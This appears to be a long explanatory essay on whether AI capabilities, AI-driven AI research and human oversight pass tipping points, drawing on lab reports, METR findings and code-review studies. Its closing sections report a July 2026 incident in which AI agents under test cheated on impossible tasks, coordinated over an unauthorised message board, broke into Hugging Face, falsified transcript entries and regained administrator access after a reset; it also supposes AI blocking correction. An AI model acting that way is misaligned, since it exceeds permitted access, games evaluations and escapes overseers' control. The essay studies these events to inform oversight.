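Lubana and colleagues tried to predict a transition from the structure of what a model has to learn. They invented a small language with 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, all divided into ten classes. A sentence was valid only if it followed the grammar and matched each entity with properties from its own class. They then trained a small language model on a constant supply of new sentences.

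The theory draws on percolation, the study of how separate clusters join up as links form between them. Entities and properties are points in a network, and an entity is linked to a property if the two appear together in the training data. Suppose the data includes sentences in which a man walks, a man is stoic and a lawyer walks, but none in which a lawyer is stoic. A path still runs from lawyer to walking to man to stoic, so the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. No path connects the lawyer to ringing, a property that only telephones have.

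With few links, the network consists of small, separate clusters. If |E| is the number of entities, |K| the number of properties and p the chance that any given pair is linked, each entity has about p|K| properties, and each property leads back to about p|E| entities. One entity therefore reaches about p²|E||K| others in two steps. When this number exceeds one, each round of steps reaches more entities than the last, and a large cluster forms. The threshold is thus

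p = 1/√(|E||K|)

This is the same arithmetic as the runaway condition for a climate feedback. One class in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which gives 162,000 possible pairs. By the formula, a large cluster starts to form once about 400 of those pairs are linked.

An order parameter is a measurement that shows whether a new structure has formed. For example, the alignment of atoms shows whether a liquid has crystallised. For the network, the order parameter is the size of the largest cluster. For the trained model, Lubana's team used the share of generated sentences that were grammatical and the share that combined words in permitted ways.

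The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. After about 1,000 it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and its ability to unscramble jumbled sentences improved soon afterwards. It took longer to learn which descriptions fit which entities. Its score on this stayed low, then rose steadily to 30 to 35 per cent. Memory of pairs it had already read could account for at most about 20 per cent, so the model must have been inferring new ones.

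The percolation theory concerns this last stage. More training supplies more links, so if the number of entities stays fixed, the transition should come after a number of steps proportional to √|K|. Four times as many properties should then double the training needed. When Lubana's team varied the number of properties, the transition in the description score moved as predicted. But the training needed for the transition in unscrambling grew in proportion to |K|^1.5, so four times as many properties meant eight times as much training. The team could not explain this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

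The model predicted how one transition would move when the language changed, which is more than most accounts of emergence have achieved. It did not predict the training step at which a given model would change, and it did not cover the more abrupt gain after 1,000 steps. The transition it described is also gentler than a fold. The largest cluster grows continuously from almost nothing once the threshold is passed, so the chart shows a bend. Removing links at random would break up the cluster at the same density at which it formed, so the network has no hysteresis. To apply the idea to a commercial model, someone would have to identify the relevant entities and links in ordinary language, which Lubana's team left for later work.

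### Evidence from a very small model

Hong and Hong make the most direct recent claim of a transition in a small language model, based on their Shakespeare experiment. They trained the model with five seeds and found a shift at about the same point in each run, between steps 230 and 250. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The variety of misspelled words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply, while fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". Hong and Hong interpret the temporary increase in errors as a sign that the model was crossing a barrier between two states.

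They present the agreement between their measures as proof that the shift is not an effect of scoring. But almost all the measures depend on first sorting words into correct and incorrect, and a word is correct only if every letter is right. This is a mild form of the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer's team criticised, so the measures that share it do not provide independent evidence.

The experiment also used only one design and one small set of texts. Hong and Hong have not tested whether the shift becomes sharper in larger models, as a real phase transition should, or settled whether it is discontinuous or continuous. Their result is therefore weak evidence about models millions of times more expensive.

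### Single benchmarks and the overall trend

Recent results from frontier models show the same contrast between single tasks and the average. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's model of that name, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model reached 62.7 per cent in September.

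Steady, very fast progress would produce much the same scores, even though a rise from almost nothing to more than half in six months looks like a jump. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success were 1 to 199 in March, about 1 to 2.3 on 24 July and about 1.7 to 1 on 3 September. The odds rose about 86-fold over the first four months or so, or about threefold a month, and nearly fourfold over the next six weeks, or about 2.7-fold a month. Three results from two developers can't establish that progress was steady, but a threshold isn't needed to explain them. Test designers also look for problems that current models fail, so scores on a new test tend to start near zero, where the curve is flat, just before it steepens.

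Astra's score of 62.7 per cent came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. Comparing the 99.9 per cent with the March score would mix progress in the models with a change in test conditions.

The overall trend looks smoother in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year compared with roughly 8 before. The growth rate rose, but the score did not jump. Epoch's September 2026 analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts the newer model at 167.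 Projecting the trend from GPT-5 gives 165 or 166, so Astra was less than two months ahead of it. A faster pace could come from more spending, better methods or AI's own contribution to research, and the index does not distinguish between them.

A capability index can rise smoothly even when individual abilities jump. Suppose a model must learn 1,000 separate skills, each worth a thousandth of the total score. If it learns each skill abruptly but at a different time, the total rises in steps too small to notice. A smooth rise in the index is therefore good evidence against a jump in overall AI capability, but almost no evidence against a jump in one dangerous skill.

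### What would count as a capability jump

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning by a different Zhao, recommends several checks before anyone accepts a claim of emergence. Researchers should try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look inside the network for measures that move before the score does. Together with the problems described above, these checks suggest what a convincing case would need:

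- Someone published a forecast with a margin of error beforehand, and the result lies well outside it.
- The rise appears under a partial-credit score that suits the task, as well as under a pass-or-fail score.
- The test, the harness and the number of attempts stay the same.
- Repeated training runs at closely spaced sizes put the rise in about the same place.
- Several tasks that depend on the same underlying skill improve together.

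The rise on ARC-AGI-3 does not meet the first requirement, because a new test has no earlier trend to extrapolate. The toy language comes closest to meeting the requirements, since its transitions appeared under several scores and affected related tasks, but it is far simpler than anything a frontier model learns. For frontier models, the fourth requirement is the hardest to meet, because few developers would pay to train the same model ten times.

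Giving partial credit takes far fewer resources. Developers who test a model on a dangerous task could publish its success rate on each step as well as on the whole task. In the 50-step example, a regulator who saw only the 0.5 per cent score might conclude that the danger was remote. The 90 per cent rate per step would show that a tenfold cut in errors, or one reliable retry of each failed step, would make success more likely than failure.

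## Whether AI research done by AI has a runaway threshold

Epoch's index has climbed faster since 2024 without jumping, and one possible reason is that AI now helps to build AI. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. As AI improves, it can do more of this work, which improves AI further.

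In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement can make the next one harder. The feedback loop Good described speeds up progress only if better AI more than makes up for this added difficulty.

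People call this loop recursive self-improvement but disagree about what the term covers. Two researchers at METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for research that runs without people or for growth faster than exponential. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the dispute by asking about self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They distinguish this from automation, since AI could do all the research and still run into diminishing returns, and from an intelligence explosion, which they define as capability going to infinity in finite time.

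### One equation with three kinds of growth

Let A stand for the level of AI capability, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^p

The exponent p combines the help that better AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The table shows what happens if A starts at 1.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
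| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

At p = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. At p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

Early data barely separate the three cases. At t = 0.5, A has grown by more than half in all of them, and the highest value is only 14 per cent above the lowest, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall in progress unlikely because its curves show no flattening so far. But at this stage, a curve with p = 0.5 would hardly look flatter than an exponential.

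Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how the equation follows from a standard economic model of research, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently it uses them, then L rises in proportion to A. The exponent becomes

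p = 1 + λ − β

Progress now accelerates if λ is greater than β.

### Crossing the threshold without a jump

The value p = 1 is a threshold but not a fold, because A has no stable state on either side of it that could vanish. If p rose slowly from 0.9 to 1.1, neither A nor its rate of growth would jump. The percentage growth rate would stop falling and begin to rise, and for some time the curve of A might look much as it did before.

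The threshold has no hysteresis either. The percentage growth rate would start to rise when p went above 1 and start to fall again when p dropped back below 1. People would keep the capability they had gained, but the acceleration would end.

### How long an improvement echoes

The loop of AI doing AI research comes closer to a true tipping system when its feedback gain, g, is below 1. Suppose a new debugging tool produces one extra unit of progress. As with a climate feedback, each round of research then adds g times as much as the one before, so the extra progress totals 1/(1 − g) units. The extra progress per round shrinks toward zero, so it has a resting state, even though AI capability does not.

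| Feedback gain g | Total effect of a boost of 1 | Echo after 5 rounds | Rounds until the echo is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.59 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.95 | 230 |

The echoes last longer as g approaches 1. Researchers could therefore detect critical slowing down by measuring how quickly the effect of an identifiable improvement fades from one generation of models to the next. This would take a long time, because if each round lasts six months, an echo at g = 0.9 needs 11 years to fall below a tenth of the original boost.

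It should be easier to see this threshold approaching than to see a fold approaching. If new staff and chips add one unit of progress every round, the total pace settles at 1/(1 − g), which is 2 units a round at g = 0.5 and 10 at g = 0.9. The pace of AI research would therefore multiply well before g reached 1. In the simplified Stommel ocean, by contrast, the current still had half its strength when its stable state vanished. But the pace gives this warning only if g rises slowly. If g jumped from 0.5 to 0.9, the pace would rise from 2 to just 2.8 in the next round and 3.5 in the one after, still far below 10.

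The closest published work to this idea is by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an infection:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the extra research productivity that better AI could provide, and χ is the share of it that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. R plays the part of g. Below 1, a small lead over the expected path shrinks, and above 1 it grows. Near the threshold it changes at the rate

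vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

where v is the speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement speeds up research. This rate passes smoothly through zero at R = 1. As an illustration, take vσ as 1 per year and τ as six months. At R = 0.9 a lead halves in about 10 years, and at R = 1.1 it doubles in about 11. A few years of noisy data could not distinguish the two.

Burtsev concludes that AI research could cross the threshold before anyone noticed. Fast progress wouldn't prove that it had, because more money and chips raise v without changing R.

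With constant outside inputs in this model, a laboratory that gains six months stays six months ahead, and its lead shrinks only because six months of progress amounts to less and less as research gets harder. The shrinking lead therefore adds no information beyond the slowing growth curve. Measuring the lead becomes useful when staff and computing power are growing, because that growth can keep the curve steep even if the feedback is weak.

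Measuring a single laboratory might not be enough to tell whether the industry has crossed the threshold. Suppose two laboratories each have a gain of 0.6 from their own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have a gain of 1.1. In Burtsev's model, sharing tools and ideas can push an industry over the threshold this way even when each laboratory is below it on its own.

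### A first estimate of the gain

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate how strong the loop is now. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three elasticities, which corresponds to the feedback gain, exceeds 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another.

The first elasticity is the return to research, which is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from each 1 per cent of extra research effort. Algorithms count as twice as efficient if they reach the same capability with half the computing power. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and computing power for experiments, so the estimate is about 1.

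The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability. On the economists' scale it is about 6.5, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Almost no data exist for the third, the effect of capability on research effort, so the economists calculated how large it would have to be to reach the runaway threshold. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

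For a rough comparison with reality, they took the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. At the start, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which puts the feedback gain a little below 0.6. At that strength, the loop more than doubles the effect of any improvement but does not run away.

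Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers gave 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would be only about 4 per cent a point. Research also depends on more than labour, so speeding up engineers does not speed up research by the same factor.

The estimate could also be too low, because it averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 10 per cent in total, each of the last eight would have raised it by about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold.

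The return to research is just as uncertain. One estimate the economists list has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year. Using that figure instead of the tripling lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, which the loop already passes. But research effort may have more than tripled. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent running coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return and raise the threshold again. In their note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

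*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, rates acceleration as more likely. It considers what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research, and uses r for the number of times software doubles when research input doubles. Past gains in efficiency give values of r from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem-solving programs, and one overall estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought put the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent from better software alone, 65 per cent from better chip designs alone, and 80 per cent from robots building more chips. These odds ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

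The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Forethought's r is close to the economists' return to research, and both are near 1. The economists multiply their figure by AI's current, partial contribution to research, while Forethought assumes that AI does all of it. If AI did take over all the work and research effort rose in proportion to AI's efficiency, the gain would equal r, which is so close to the threshold that a small error in the estimate could change the conclusion about whether progress would run away.

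### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

The gain can also fall as research speeds up, because the parts AI doesn't help with begin to limit the rest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same effect inside the training process. Suppose training a model requires two procedures, each of which needs 50 units of computing power. If AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to a hundredth, the total falls from 100 to 50.5. Efficiency has nearly doubled, but it can hardly improve further until AI also finds savings in the other procedure. The economists expect such growth spurts, in which the loop is strong enough to accelerate for a while and then weakens.

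Computing power may be the hardest limit to remove. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A laboratory that replaced ten researchers with a thousand AI agents would still have the same chips to test their ideas on. The agents might design better experiments and need fewer of them, but Cunningham's team cites only one attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments, and its results were inconclusive.

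Some improvements in algorithms also work only in large training runs. As an extreme case, the economists consider a world in which

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further achieves nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Real algorithms are probably less dependent on scale than this. To the extent that they are dependent, however, automated research would have to wait for data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

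Data could be another limit, particularly for skills that are hard to check automatically. AI might become very good at shortening training runs, where a computer can measure success, while improving slowly at work that requires judgement. Algorithmic research could then run away without a similar acceleration in AI's other abilities.

More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which are used to build even more capable models. The 15 per cent threshold leaves this loop out. Including it would make acceleration easier to reach, although building factories and power stations takes much longer than changing software.

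### Infinite growth needs ever shorter cycles

In the first table, A becomes infinite at t = 2 when p is 1.5. Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as continuous. In reality, a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

A fixed generation time prevents A from becoming infinite at any finite date, because A can take only a finite number of steps by then, each of finite size. If improvements in the p = 1.5 example take effect only every half unit of time, A reaches about 8.8 at t = 2 and 72 at t = 3, which is still faster than exponential growth.

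Growth can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before it, as they do in an old model by Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers run on their own chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. The cycles have to shorten quickly enough, because if they last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length has no limit.

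Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Replacing the machines that make today's chips would take decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such changes probably stop helping eventually if the model itself stays the same. Once generations can't get any shorter, if each one still adds a constant percentage, growth becomes exponential again at a higher rate and later levels off.

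This makes a literal explosion less likely, but it gives little reassurance about safety. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year without crossing any threshold.

Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out infinite growth, because it depends on how the feedback behaves at capability levels AI has not yet reached. A measured p above 1 is some evidence for infinite growth, but p could fall later. The economists' estimate partly avoids this problem because it concerns only whether the loop is strong enough now. They say that even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

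### What the laboratories report

AI already does much of the routine work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, since an agent can write a lot of code that adds little.

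OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, the share of whole tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of the work of launching them. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months.

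The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures measure how much work AI does, not how much that work improves the next model. Anthropic has set itself a more relevant threshold, based on the pace of research. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company has promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

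METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Test scores, including those of three unreleased models, began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. A burst of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the change but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

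The two findings are closer than they look. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, puts the central estimate at 1.9 times. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, just below Anthropic's limit. METR's range is wide enough that the true figure could be on either side of that limit.

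METR's estimate also calls for caution. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling its shares to the public, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. METR itself said that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions to the essential stages of training without human help, though it found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle to progress in the coming year.

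Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not show that the loop had passed its threshold. In the simple loop, a gain of only 0.5 is enough for the pace to settle at twice its former level. But the pace takes many rounds to settle, so a recent doubling could also be an early effect of a larger gain.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the twofold figure understates AI's effect. AI speeds up research work but does not supply more chips, and research has diminishing returns, so the work must have sped up by much more than twofold. If progress grows with the square root of research work, for example, doubling the pace takes four times the work. This argument supports large claims about AI's usefulness, but it also implies a weaker feedback loop, because each increase in research work produces a smaller increase in progress.

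### Measuring the feedback directly

Laboratories could reduce much of this uncertainty by publishing information they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show whether a shortage of researchers or of computing power is holding research back.

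Measuring the effect of capability on research productivity requires an experiment, such as randomly giving some teams a better model than others. A difference of one index point between the models would be hard to detect, because at the threshold it would raise productivity by only 15 per cent. A five-point difference would roughly double it.

Burtsev would also measure how much of each gain reaches the next system and how much spreads to other laboratories. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

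Researchers can study the whole loop on a small scale by letting an AI research agent repeatedly rewrite itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets conditions for this test. A single run has to produce several successive improvements, since one could be luck. Every version gets the same evaluation budget, so that extra computing power isn't mistaken for a better method. The improvements must carry over to tasks that weren't used to select them, and the final agent has to compete with a strong human-designed agent. If each improvement in such a run were about half the size of the one before, the gain would be about 0.5, though only for the small part of AI research that the agent could change.

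OpenAI argues that laboratories should be required to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Voluntary disclosure has already been incomplete. The public version of METR's report omits most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate, so outsiders have to take that number largely on trust.

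## Whether loss of control would be sudden and hard to reverse

Faster AI research would leave people less time to check what AI systems do, but it would not by itself remove their ability to intervene. That ability could tip with hysteresis, as an ice sheet does, only if control fails at a threshold, where slightly more AI autonomy or slightly more work for the overseers makes a large difference, and does not come back when people restore the earlier conditions. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe needs both conditions. Either can occur without the other, since a skill that fades steadily with disuse may be slow to rebuild without any threshold, and a queue can pass a threshold and recover completely.

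### A queue that fails and recovers

Consider again a team that can check 100 AI actions a day. In the standard random-arrival queue, actions arrive at unpredictable moments, checks vary in length, and the team handles one action at a time. If λ actions arrive each day and the team can check μ, the mean time from arrival to clearance is

1/(μ − λ)

This follows because, over a long period, the queue must grow from n actions to n + 1 as often as it shrinks back. A queue of n + 1 is therefore λ/μ times as likely as a queue of n. Averaging over all lengths gives a mean of λ/(μ − λ) actions in the queue, and dividing that by the arrival rate, λ, gives the mean time.

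| Actions arriving a day | Mean number waiting or under review | Mean time to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 29 minutes |
| 80 | 4 | 1.2 hours |
| 90 | 9 | 2.4 hours |
| 95 | 19 | 4.8 hours |
| 99 | 99 | 1 day |

The workload roughly doubles from the first row to the last, but the delay grows fiftyfold. Actions have to wait even when the team has spare capacity overall, because they arrive in clusters and reviewers can't check them in advance during quiet hours.

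Recovery from a surge also slows as the workload nears review capacity, as the earlier example of a review backlog showed. If 101 actions arrive each day, the backlog has no stable level and grows by about one action a day for as long as that workload lasts.

This failure is reversible, however. If 110 actions a day arrive for 100 days, the backlog reaches about 1,000. Cutting arrivals to 90 a day clears it in another 100 days, and the mean delay then returns to 2.4 hours. The threshold is 100 actions a day for both failure and recovery. A chart of backlog against workload would show a loop, but only because the team needs time to catch up.

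### How oversight could get stuck

The queue gains hysteresis if overload makes the reviewing worse. Suppose reviewers clear 100 actions a day, but start to hurry once the backlog passes 300, so that 30 of those 100 come back as new problems. They then permanently clear only 70 a day. With 90 new actions a day, a backlog of 200 shrinks by 10 a day, while a backlog of 400 grows by 20. A team that failed when the workload passed 100 a day recovers only if the workload falls below 70. Even at a steady 90 a day, one bad week could push the backlog past 300, which would be noise-induced tipping.

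Managers could also hire temporary reviewers until the backlog drops below 300, when the regular team could cope with 90 a day again. This would change the state of the system without changing the control parameter, which nobody can do for an ice sheet.

Lost skill would make that remedy harder to apply. Reviewers who let AI do the checking get less practice, and companies may stop training new reviewers. If capacity falls from 100 to 60 over several years, a workload that was once manageable becomes too much, and temporary staff with the right experience may no longer exist.

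Dependence on AI systems makes reducing their workload more disruptive, so people might never do it even though they could. A hospital that has reorganised its appointments around AI could still switch it off, but patients would go untreated while staff rebuilt the old procedures.

Loss of control would be hardest to reverse if AI systems resisted correction. In the other examples, people still decide how many actions the systems take. If a system could block attempts to limit its access, overseers could not reduce the workload even if they had the time, skill and will to do so.

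### A company that doubled its output

The best long record of human review under pressure comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

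Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Total volume tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, nine in ten changes that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The delay for all changes fell again because more of them bypassed careful human review.

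So the company avoided the runaway backlog of the queue model by examining less of the work. A manager who watched only the overall delay would have concluded that the problem had passed. The share of AI actions that somebody examines may be a better state variable for human oversight than the length of the queue.

Review can decline without a loss of control. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and long-term problems. Some of the reviews that developers stopped doing may have caught little.

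The study can't show whether the change is reversible, because the volume of code never fell back. It cites research on how reliance on AI might erode reviewers' skills, but doesn't measure those skills. A company could test for hysteresis by returning one team to its old workload for a few months. If written comments recovered to 39 per cent, the overload would have left no lasting damage.

Other evidence suggests that the company was not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. For operators of fleets of AI agents, the share with human review fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Among projects active throughout, it fell only to about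 40 per cent, so part of the drop came from newer projects that had less review from the start.

Code review may also show the first step of a loop in which people become increasingly dependent on AI. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that reviewers adopt AI because they have more code to review. In the accompanying survey, 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and 25 per cent used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The loop would be complete only if using AI also made people worse at reviewing without it, which neither the survey nor the interviews establish.

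### How the July 2026 attack spread

Overseers can also lose control within days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode from messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

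OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them apart. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up sharing an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The number of agents who had posted on the board grew steadily at first, from 53 after three hours to 76 after six, and many more arrived when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Participation in the attack rose much faster, from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent within hours on 11 July, after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

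The steep rise could mean that the agents reached a critical mass, where each one that joined made the next more likely to join, until the process sustained itself. A simpler explanation is that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same research model, so they would tend to react alike to the same news. If each of the 533 agents already established on the board had a 90 per cent chance of joining when it heard of the success, about 480 would have joined without influencing one another.

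Some agents influenced others by acting as coordinators and assigning them work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Researchers would have to compare agents that had read the same news while different numbers of others were taking part to identify a critical mass. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out.

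The reconstruction has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

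### A reset that lasted about a day

The attack wound down before OpenAI knew its agents were behind it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but think an unexpected external process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

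An earlier attempt at containment is more informative about reversibility. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving messages for each other in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the 26th. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. The agents' heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took down the shared service the agents had been using, cancelled their credentials and started a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to communicate.

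OpenAI's clean start was like clearing the queue's backlog. If the agents' good behaviour had been stable under the existing conditions, the clean start should have restored it for more than a day. The impossible tasks, the persistent agents and the shared service all remained, so the old behaviour may have been the only stable outcome. That would be a lack of control without hysteresis, and removing those causes should fix it.

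But the earlier episode may also have had a lasting effect on the system. OpenAI notes that it trained the research model while agents had the first message board. If the model learned then to look for other agents, erasing the messages could not undo that learning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to trace such causes after an incident and check whether the developer's planned remedies address them.

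The earlier activity had a clearer lasting effect on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found and used material left over from it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. Stopping the original agents had therefore not restored the original conditions.

OpenAI began a much more extensive final clean-up on 20 July. It stopped the tests, rebuilt the affected systems and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it reported shutting down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found and closed one more version. Ending a single test run in June might have prevented most of this. The extra effort needed later resembles hysteresis, though one company could still reverse the changes in about ten days.

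80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack the first known case of a company losing control of its AI systems so badly. For several days OpenAI failed to prevent or constrain what its agents did, which meets part of the definition of loss of control. The loss was local and temporary, since people could still shut the agents down, but they could not undo the breach of private data.

### Russell, Christiano and the slow route to no return

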